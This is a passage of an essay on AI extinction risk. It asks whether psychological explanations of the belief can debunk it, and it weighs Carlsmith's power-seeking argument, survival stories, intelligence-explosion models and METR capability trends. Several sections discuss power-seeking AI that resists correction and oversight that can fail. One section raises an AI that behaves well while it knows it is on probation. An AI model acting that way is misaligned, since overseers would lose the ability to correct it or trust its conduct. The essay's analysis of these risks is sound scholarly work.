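In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied experts' arguments by using several language models to analyze what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted each speaker's conclusions and premises, paired optimists with pessimists, and looked for the claims on which each pair disagreed. They then traced these to root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were resolved. The table compares the kinds of premise speakers used about existential risk with the kinds of root disagreement.

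| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether we could recover from a failure. In the debate over AI companions, by contrast, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, so the method can detect differences in values when they exist.

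This makes it less likely that believers and sceptics simply want different things, but it doesn't rule out hidden motives. Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public, which they say may differ from the reasons that persuaded those people. For example, a man who rejects a job because he is afraid of flying may talk only about the salary. Motives can also influence people most on questions that nobody can yet settle, and most of the disagreements in the table are about such questions. The language models could also have misjudged some arguments. Two people checked 200 of the chains of reasoning that the models had extracted and had no objection to 196, but this check didn't cover the later comparisons between speakers.

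The data also allow a rough test of Cegłowski's claim that long chains of reasoning lead clever people to absurd conclusions. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so believers' arguments don't appear to be much longer than other people's.

### Whether believers change their minds

If people hold a belief because of the evidence, new evidence should change how strongly they hold it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI discuss the risk with 11 who were not. According to the institute's 2024 report, the worried group, all specialists, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how divided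 experts are in general. But Koçak and colleagues note that the discussion did little to close it.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from the institute's larger tournament in 2022. Both sceptics and believers were stubborn, so the stubbornness is no more evidence that believers need their belief than that sceptics need theirs. A simpler explanation is that the participants already knew the main arguments, and hearing them again, however well put, gave them no new evidence.

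Forecasts published over several years are a better test because the evidence changes in the meantime. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of them human extinction. Later that year the group moved its predicted dates for advanced AI several years later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier again.

Postponing a predicted date is weak evidence that a forecaster responds to new information, because disappointed prophets do it too. When Christ failed to return by the spring of 1844, the followers of the American preacher William Miller settled on that October. Moving a date in both directions is better evidence, especially when forecasters publish the model behind their dates, so that others can check whether a change follows from new data. But these revisions concern when advanced AI will arrive, and a forecaster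 can make them every quarter without reconsidering whether superintelligence would kill us.

Probability theory provides a stricter test. A forecaster should not be able to predict which way she will change her mind. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 20% and is awaiting the results of a safety test that she thinks is equally likely to go well or badly. If a good result would lower her estimate to 10% and a bad one would raise it to 30%, her estimates are consistent, because those two figures average 20%. If a good result would leave her estimate at 20% and a bad one would raise it to 30%, it should already be 25%. Over many revisions, a person who reasons well should therefore move up about as much as down. Someone whose estimate rises with every piece of news is either very unlucky or not weighing the news properly, as is a sceptic whose estimate only falls. Few people publish their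 estimates often enough for anyone to apply this test.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a conversation with a chatbot, using evidence chosen to answer each person's own reasons, substantially weakened belief in conspiracy theories for a long time. These results count against psychologists' frequent assumption that such believers ignore the facts because they want to believe, though a belief that responds to evidence may still serve a need. Field's readings may have had so little effect because everyone in a group received the same text, whatever their doubts were.

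The tone of a reply can matter too. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment with counterarguments on issues each participant cared deeply about. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, but vitriolic ones pushed them further towards their original view. If the same is true of AI, telling believers they belong to an apocalypse cult will tend to make them more certain.

### Why it is hard to detect motivated reasoning

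Suppose researchers show believers and sceptics a study of AI safety. They describe the same methods to everyone, but tell half the readers that the study found AI dangerous and the other half that it found AI safe. Believers rate the study more highly when it finds danger, and sceptics when it finds safety. Both groups seem to be protecting the conclusion they like.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, explain why this doesn't follow. Such an experiment is meant to change only whether the reader likes the result, but it also changes whether the result fits the reader's other beliefs, and that is a legitimate reason to rate a study differently. If your bathroom scales show that you gained 20 kilos overnight, you will doubt the scales, and you would doubt them just as much if they showed a 20-kilo loss, even if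 you were hoping to lose weight.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all safety studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and give it only 50% of the time. Suppose also that two readers use this information correctly and neither prefers a particular answer.

| Reader | Chance that AI is dangerous, before reading | Chance that the study is sound if it finds danger | Chance that the study is sound if it finds safety |
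|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 80% | 60% | 34% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 34% | 60% |

Both readers reason perfectly from different starting points, but each trusts the study much more when it agrees with what she already believes. An experimenter who saw only their ratings could easily accuse both of bias. Their starting points may come from wishful thinking or fear, but the experiment can't show that.

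Tappin and colleagues make the same objection to experiments that attribute one message to different sources. Believers who find an argument more convincing when it comes from Geoffrey Hinton than from Yann LeCun may be loyal to their side. Or they may think Hinton has better judgement about AI, in which case his support gives them a better reason to accept the argument.

To detect motivated reasoning, researchers would have to change what people want without changing what they know. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in the 1990s using a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They assigned students to the side of the plaintiff or the defendant and paid them for correctly predicting how much the judge had awarded. Some students learned their side before reading the case file, and others afterwards. The two sides' predictions were further apart among students who learned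 their side before reading. All the students read the same file and were assigned a side, so knowing their side while reading must have widened the gap.

Researchers could run a similar experiment about AI. They could recruit 2,000 people with no firm opinion and give them all the same evidence from safety tests. Half would receive shares in AI companies, and half would get paid work for a campaign to slow AI down. Within each half, some people would learn their role before reading the evidence and the rest afterwards. Everyone would then predict a result that researchers could check within months, such as how often the next leading model will disobey its instructions in a particular test, and would earn a bonus for accuracy. If the predictions of shareholders and campaigners were further apart among people who had known their role while reading, the roles must have affected how they read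 the evidence. Comparing each side's predictions with the actual result would also suggest which side was further off.

Such an experiment would test the influence of money and loyalty much better than that of the need for meaning, because researchers can't assign people to spend ten years in a community that expects the end of the world. It would also use a forecast that people can check, and motives may have more influence on forecasts that nobody can check, such as the chance of human extinction.

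## When the origin of a belief counts against it

If researchers ran that experiment and found that owning shares or working for a campaign changes how people read the evidence, the finding might still have no bearing on the risk itself. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if this is true, rejecting the ideas because of it would be the genetic fallacy, since the reasons Marx gave for them might still be good.

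The origin of a belief does sometimes count against it. If a friend accuses her neighbour of theft, and you learn that she tossed a coin to decide whether to believe it, her accusation no longer gives you a reason to think the neighbour is guilty. So we need a way to tell whether an explanation of the belief in AI extinction gives us a similar reason to discount it.

### Bulverism

The writer C. S. Lewis attacked this way of arguing in an essay that the website Lewisiana dates to 1941. He called it Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he never has to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain what led them to their mistake.

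In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, Lewis says to "work through the sum yourself". If a man thinks he has plenty of money in the bank and you suspect wishful thinking, you have to add up his accounts, because studying his character won't show whether he is right. His wish to be rich matters only if you find a mistake, which it may explain.

By this standard, Marc Andreessen's remark about an apocalypse cult is Bulverism unless he also shows that the cult is wrong. Maciej Cegłowski does better because he answers the believers' argument first. Believers also commit Bulverism when they attribute a sceptic's calm to his salary without first showing that he should be worried.

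Lewis also complained that Bulverists find only causes behind other people's beliefs and only reasons behind their own, according to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). But a cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White says he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief. Finding a cause therefore isn't enough to discredit a belief, since every belief has one.

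Lewis's advice works well for people who can check the argument themselves, but most people can't work out whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and the experts who try get different answers. Someone who has to rely on experts has good reason to ask what influenced the experts' views.

### The two premises

A debunking argument says that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Kahane gives the general form:

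1. **Causal premise:** a certain influence explains why the person holds the belief.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that influence doesn't track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

An influence tracks the truth, roughly, if it tends to make people believe something when it is true and not when it is false. Kahane gives a doting mother's love as an example of an influence that doesn't. She admires whatever her son does, and would have admired him just as much if he had done the opposite.

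The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the influence has to explain the belief so fully that nothing connected with the truth helped produce it. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician, because he might not have taken up physics, but that doesn't cast doubt on relativity. If a teenager becomes interested in AI because of *The Terminator* and then studies machine learning for ten years, the film explains why she looked into the subject but may not explain what she concluded.

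People can also adopt a belief for a bad reason and later find good reasons to keep it. Kahane doesn't count such a belief as debunked unless the original motive also led them to the later reasons. The couple who fell in love with a damp house had reasons for ignoring the surveyor, but they found those reasons only because they wanted the house.

We can rarely show that an influence fully explains a belief. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) offers a test that needs less information. It starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups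 knew the same arguments. Cohen had no reason to think Oxford was better at finding the truth, so he had reason to worry that his own view was mistaken.

Vavova's rule is that you should become less sure of a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. She explains why this matters with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and decide that your grandmother needs a puppy. Then the experimenters tell you that half the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers read the data in a particular way, and they won't say which kind you saw. You can't conclude that you saw the harmless video because pets obviously do help, since that relies on the judgement the cues may have distorted.

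Someone who wasn't in the experiment can ignore the possibility that hidden cues affected her, because she has no evidence that they did. Vavova insists on this distinction between possible and probable error. If a critic tells a safety researcher that she might believe in the risk only because it gives her life meaning, he has described a possible error, and she needn't change her mind. But if he showed that half of her colleagues believed in it for that reason, she should become less confident.

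Some cases fall in between. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls them "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. He argues that the worry still has practical significance. For example, the safety researcher might notice that almost everyone on her fellowship reached the same conclusion, and decide to spend a month with the best critics she can find.

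### Which premise is weaker

Each psychological explanation of the belief in AI extinction becomes a debunking argument if someone adds that the psychological influence is unrelated to whether the belief is true. These arguments don't all fail for the same reason.

| Explanation | Supposed influence | Weaker premise | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid story | A gripping, detailed scenario | Causal | Many believers know much more about AI than a story |
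| Illusion of foresight | Long arguments about the far future | Epistemic | Arguing is one of the main ways people find out the truth |
| Control and meaning | A wish for order or purpose | Causal | The key experiments mostly failed when researchers repeated them |
| Projection | Technologists' own ambition | Causal | The worry seems to have started outside the technology companies |
| Prejudice | Distrust of unfamiliar minds | Epistemic | Some differences between AIs and people may be dangerous |
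| Self-interest | Money, status or influence | Causal | Some believers gave up money |

The epistemic premise is easy to accept when the influence is a wish for purpose, because someone who wants her life to matter would want it just as much if AI were harmless. It is nearly as easy to accept when the influence is a vivid story, because added details can make a story seem more likely when they can't actually make it so (the conjunction fallacy). But it is hard to show that either influence produced the belief, and the answer differs from person to person. If a man's only reason for believing in AI extinction is that he has seen *The Terminator*, his belief is unjustified, even if a researcher with the same belief has excellent reasons for it.

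The illusion of foresight presents the opposite difficulty. Nobody doubts that arguments helped persuade people like Eliezer Yudkowsky. Tyler Cowen therefore has to show that arguments about the far future are worthless as a guide to it, and the mixed record of AI forecasts doesn't show that.

Robin Hanson's charge of prejudice has a similar weakness. As Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction shows, it depends on the assumption that AIs are no more dangerous than future humans. The epistemic premise may also fail for projection, because what executives have seen their own companies do could be evidence about AI.

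Self-interest needs separate treatment because it can lead people either to believe in the danger or to pretend they do. An executive who talks himself into believing in it because that attracts investors has a belief that someone could debunk. If he is only pretending, there is no belief to debunk, but we should still give his warning less weight.

Debunking disbelief requires the same two premises. The relief of thinking that everything will be fine doesn't track the truth, but a believer also has to show that the sceptic was convinced by this relief rather than by knowledge of machine learning.

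### Why debunking doesn't bring the risk to zero

A successful debunking argument takes away someone's justification for a belief but gives hardly any reason to think the belief is false. Kahane calls such arguments "purely negative" for this reason. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off at random gives you no evidence about whether your house is on fire.

Imagine, using invented numbers, 1,000 technologies that might be able to end humanity, of which 100 really can. Before you ask any experts, the chance that a given technology is dangerous, called the prior, is 10%. Suppose experts believe in the danger 90% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. They will believe in 90 real dangers and 180 imaginary ones. If all you know about a technology is that the experts think it dangerous, the chance that they are right is 90 out of 270, or about 33%.

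Suppose the experts have a motive to believe in danger, perhaps because raising alarm helps them win grants, and this motive leads them to believe in 80% of the imaginary dangers instead of 20%.

| What influences the experts | Real dangers they believe in | Imaginary dangers they believe in | Chance that a danger they believe in is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly evidence | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 33% |
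| Evidence and a strong motive | 90 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 11% |
| Only the motive | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10% |

The motive removes nearly all the weight of the experts' opinion, but that only returns the estimated risk to about 10%, where it started. Their opinion could push the estimate below 10% only if they were more likely to believe in an imaginary danger than a real one, and wanting grants or a sense of purpose wouldn't normally have that effect.

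A motive this strong would presumably also persuade some experts who would otherwise miss a real danger. If it persuades three quarters of the doubters whether the danger is real or imaginary, experts believe in 97.5% of real dangers and 80% of imaginary ones, and the answer rises from 11% to 12%.

The prior matters a great deal. Someone who started at 1% would rise to about 4% after hearing from unbiased experts, but only to 1.1% after hearing from biased ones. A sceptic and a believer could therefore agree completely about the experts' motives and still disagree about the risk. The calculation also assumes that the prior didn't come from the experts themselves. If you started at 10% only because you had read that AI researchers say 10%, then debunking the researchers undermines your starting point too, and you would need to work out what you would have thought without them.

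### Testimony and argument

The calculation treats the experts' belief as testimony, meaning that the fact that they believe something is evidence for it. This fits most people's situation well. A retired teacher who has never trained a model may have moved from 10% to 33% only because several famous scientists are worried. If she learns that a motive explains their worry, she should move almost all the way back to 10%.

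Someone who can check the argument for a belief can set aside the belief's origin. If a mathematician takes a bribe to prove a theorem, a colleague who follows every line of the proof can ignore the bribe, but anyone who can't follow it should be suspicious. Kahane makes a related distinction between whether a person's belief is justified and whether it could be justified. The bribed mathematician may have believed the theorem only for the money, but there may still be a good proof of it.

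The origin of a belief can still matter after you've checked the argument yourself. The person who bought the puppy had looked at the data. If a motive affects how a researcher reads the evidence, she can reread it ten times and make the same mistake each time. She learns more from having someone with different motives check her work, or from making a prediction that could turn out wrong.

Kahane observes that people eventually have to rely on intuition, especially about values, and that the origin of a belief matters most when they do, because there may be no further reasons to examine. The extinction argument is mostly about facts, but parts of it depend on judgements that nobody can yet check, such as whether people would notice in time that an AI had the wrong goals. An expert who can defend the other steps but has only an intuition about one of these should care where that intuition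 came from.

### Whether opposite motives cancel out

Both sides have motives, but the motives cancel out only if they are equally strong.

Saying that everyone is biased ignores differences in how strongly people are biased, and these differences can change what a listener should believe. The expert with the strong motive believes in 90% of real dangers and 80% of imaginary ones. A colleague whose salary has the opposite effect might dismiss 90% of imaginary dangers and 80% of real ones. If they judge independently, and she says that AI is dangerous while he says that it isn't, a listener who thought the probability of danger was 10% should stay at 10%. If his salary affects him less, and he dismisses only 30% of real dangers, the listener should go down to 4%. If he is as biased as he was at first, but she has no motive and believes in only 20% of imaginary dangers, the listener should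 go up to about 31%.

Experts who speak against their own interests deserve extra weight. Suppose a researcher's career makes her so reluctant to see danger that she recognises only 40% of real dangers, but also believes in only 5% of imaginary ones. Her warning should raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 47%, which is more than a warning from the unbiased experts would. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton resemble her, since both had built their careers on AI. However, journalists are much more likely to write about a pioneer who becomes frightened than about one who carries on. Among thousands of researchers, a few will change their minds for poor reasons, and if we hear mainly about the researchers who change their minds, each change of mind is weaker evidence than it seems.

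Experts are also less independent than the calculation assumes. If a hundred people came to believe in the risk at the same workshops, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one person's opinion, just as a hundred Oxford philosophers who accepted the distinction didn't give Cohen a hundred reasons to accept it. The same is true of a hundred engineers who learned to ignore the risk at the same company.

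According to Vavova, White thinks that learning where our beliefs came from should worry us only because it reminds us that intelligent people disagree. If he is right, the psychological explanations add little to the debate about AI extinction, because believers and sceptics already know that they disagree. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt that opinion. Her reply seems right, so even unanimous experts could be wrong about AI for a psychological reason, whether they were all alarmed or all calm.

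### The comparison with climate science

People can enjoy stories about the end of the world even when experts have good evidence for a catastrophe, as they do with climate change. In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, a 2024 post on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Neil Levy says he thinks our fascination with the apocalypse should make us discount predictions of doom to some degree, because we may find them more attractive than they deserve. Climate change sceptics have long used this argument, pointing to Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass starvation and to a supposed consensus in the 1970s that an ice age was coming.

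Levy answers that many people who talk about the end of the world don't really believe in it. In an Ipsos poll from May 2012, one in seven people around the world said that the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Yet hardly anyone seems to have taken out a large loan expecting never to repay it. He suspects that some people also enjoy predictions of climate breakdown without really believing them.

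Climate scientists behave differently. They feel anxious about the future, some decide not to have children, and they collect evidence while well-funded critics eagerly look for mistakes. Levy adds that relatively few experts accepted Ehrlich's predictions, and that most scientific papers on climate change in the 1970s predicted warming. The causal premise of the debunking argument is false for these scientists because the fascination, though it exists, doesn't explain their beliefs.

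Levy thought it was probably too soon to say whether the same is true of the experts who worry about AI. The case for their sincerity has since become stronger by his test of costly behaviour, because Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic. But Levy grants that doomsday cults have always had a few members who gave away their money. His other test, the number of experts who share the belief, gives a less clear result. The AI Impacts surveys show far more expert support than a cult gets, but far less agreement than climate scientists have reached about warming.

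A climate scientist who enjoys disaster films still has to make forecasts that match the temperatures measured each year. An AI researcher with the same taste has no such check on her estimate of extinction risk, so if the films have influenced it, she is much less likely to find out.

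## The arguments and evidence that do not depend on anyone's motives

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk directly, but anyone can break it into smaller claims, some of which can be tested against experience. Joe Carlsmith breaks one down in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He sets out six premises, estimates how likely each one is, and multiplies the probabilities.

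### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Like Geoffrey Hinton, he thinks power would help such a system achieve almost any objective. An APS system with the wrong objective might therefore resist people who try to correct it, unlike a damaged nuclear reactor, which can poison a whole region but doesn't resist the people who come to clean it up.

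He asked whether all of the following would happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
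| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he expects it to be hard to give an AI exactly the right objectives, because developers choose systems by how they behave and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But he also expects tests to reveal many problems, and lawsuits and regulation to make companies careful. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing power, and that people might respond more effectively after a disaster of that size.

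He asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. His answer varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and between about 1% and 40% when he used low or high figures for every premise. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but did not update his figures for the individual premises. His original probabilities for the last four premises multiply to 9.9%, so even certainty about the first two would have left his estimate below 10%. He must have become more worried about the later steps, or about routes to catastrophe that the argument leaves out.

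Carlsmith's six premises do not include human extinction. He defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss of civilisation's potential, which would include a future where people live on under machines they can't overrule. His 5% is therefore a p(doom) in the broad sense, and his probability of extinction would have to be lower unless he thought that losing power always led to extinction.

### What multiplying does to the answer

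Multiplying the probabilities makes it easy to see which premise someone doubts. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's other figures but puts premise 5 at 1% gets a total risk of about 0.1%, and knows to reread the argument for that premise.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can also make a risk look smaller than it is. People may not fully account for the earlier premises being true when they estimate the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that powerful AI is hard to control. If it is hard, three bad things each have a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But the three tend to happen together, so the probability of all three is actually 36.5%.

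People also hesitate to call anything 99% certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. Ten premises at 90% multiply to 35%, while ten at 99% multiply to 90%. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if somebody without any strong incentive builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

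He tried to correct for these problems by compressing the argument into three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again gave about 5%. He doubts that this proves much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Some readers thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith has people think about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should think about reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's work, thought that a 5% chance of disaster implied too much confidence, since it means being 95% sure that there won't be one. But being 95% sure that something won't happen is overconfident only if there are good reasons to expect it.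 Both objections depend on whether safety or disaster should count as the normal outcome, which arithmetic can't settle.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) rejects the sceptics' point that a long chain of reasoning fails if any one step does, because AI already does harm and even a perfectly obedient machine would be a disaster in the wrong hands. This reply doesn't defend the chain, because the harm done by a criminal who uses a chatbot to cheat pensioners isn't evidence that machines could take power.

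### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They begin with two claims: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. At least one of these has to be false for us to survive, and they describe four ways in which that could happen. They think each faces a serious difficulty:

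- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. But talent and money are pouring into the field, and millions of AIs that were merely as clever as people might be dangerous enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. But each country and company would gain by carrying on while the others stopped.
- **Alignment:** Powerful AI has no wish to destroy us. It needn't love us, and it would be enough if it cared only about mathematics. But most goals require resources that we also want, and a company whose AI ignored people would soon build another that was more useful.
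- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy them. But every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a tired operator or a faulty switch.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if the holes line up, meaning that all four stories fail, so they calculate p(doom) by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the previous ones have failed. The first four rows of the table show the chance that each story succeeds.

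| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Fan of alignment | Fan of a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| p(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

"Doom" here covers extinction, a population collapse that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The figures also cover a few thousand years, so they can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. Oversight looks especially weak over such a long period, because if safeguards have a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously in any year, they are more likely than not to fail within a thousand years.

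Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%, because they think the difficulties make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. This is their own judgement, since the multiplication can't show which inputs are reasonable. The result also depends on the number of survival stories. If they had missed a fifth with an even chance of succeeding, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to about 3%. Reluctance to be very sure of any premise lowers the estimated risk when the premises describe disaster, but raises it when they describe survival.

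They mistakenly write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. The two differ by that factor in the probability they give to destruction, but by a factor of less than three in the probability they give to survival.

The taxonomy is more useful for finding out what a sceptic relies on. The Deep Dish blogger, who expects a wise machine to be good, relies on alignment. Two of the best-argued objections to the case for risk rely mainly on a technical plateau and on oversight.

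### Whether intelligence can explode

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that it will then improve itself faster and faster until it is to us as we are to mice. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth usually slows down. He mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had been.

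He also gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down. Good ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Progress also runs into physical limits, such as the size of an atom, which limits how small a transistor can be. And a single bottleneck can hold up the rest of the work. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous, the last tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets only ten times faster. Something like this seems to be happening in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

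Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess, weather forecasting and other tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because whether gains appear steady depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess ratings, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating can mean a very large change in how often a player wins.

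The main reply is that even if new ideas get harder to find, AI ability could still explode if AI also supplies more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it can do. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, each takes three quarters as long. When the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory an unlimited number fit into four years. If every doubling takes three times as much work as the last, each takes longer than the one before and there is no explosion.

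Economists express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, where λ describes how much progress extra research effort brings and β how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth explodes if *r* is greater than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that *r* may be high enough for software but the evidence isn't conclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the returns from more efficient AI and the returns from more capable AI must each be greater than 1.

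Computing power could also limit progress, since researchers need it to run experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), much depends on whether clever thinking can replace computing power. If it can't easily, better software could cause an explosion only under conditions so favourable that human researchers could have caused one without AI. Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has shown an explosion to be likely, but the numbers are also too uncertain for anyone to rule one out.

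Carlsmith's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes this but thinks it makes the later steps harder to defend. If AI improves slowly, rival projects can keep one another in check and people have time to react. If AI has only ordinary abilities, such as hacking and making money, proponents must explain how these could defeat all of humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Thorstad's paper is about growth, but its objections mostly weaken premise 5 of an argument like Carlsmith's.

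### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have time to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals and power stations, even if models improve quickly in the laboratory.

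Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put such a machine in charge of anything important before it had proved itself in smaller jobs, and that a machine that took orders so literally would have failed at those. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and they regard deception by AI as an engineering problem.

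So far they seem to be right about the pace. In August 2026 McKinsey found that 40% of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits was still 37%. They may have been too confident, though, about the limits of AI's abilities. They predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI had beaten debating champions and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests, so the prediction hasn't failed, but it looks less likely to hold than it did.

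Believers have good replies to the argument as a whole. A machine that understands it is on probation may behave well in small jobs for that reason. Carlsmith adds that the least careful companies will use risky systems first, and others will feel they have to follow. Slow adoption also offers no protection from an AI that its developers are still testing, and the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during such testing.

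### What 2025 and 2026 added

Carlsmith published his argument before ChatGPT existed, and his first two premises now look much stronger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's table of January 2026, the figure was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. (A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to 20%.) The figure had doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. As for incentives, Tom's Hardware reported that four technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, much of it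 on data centres for AI.

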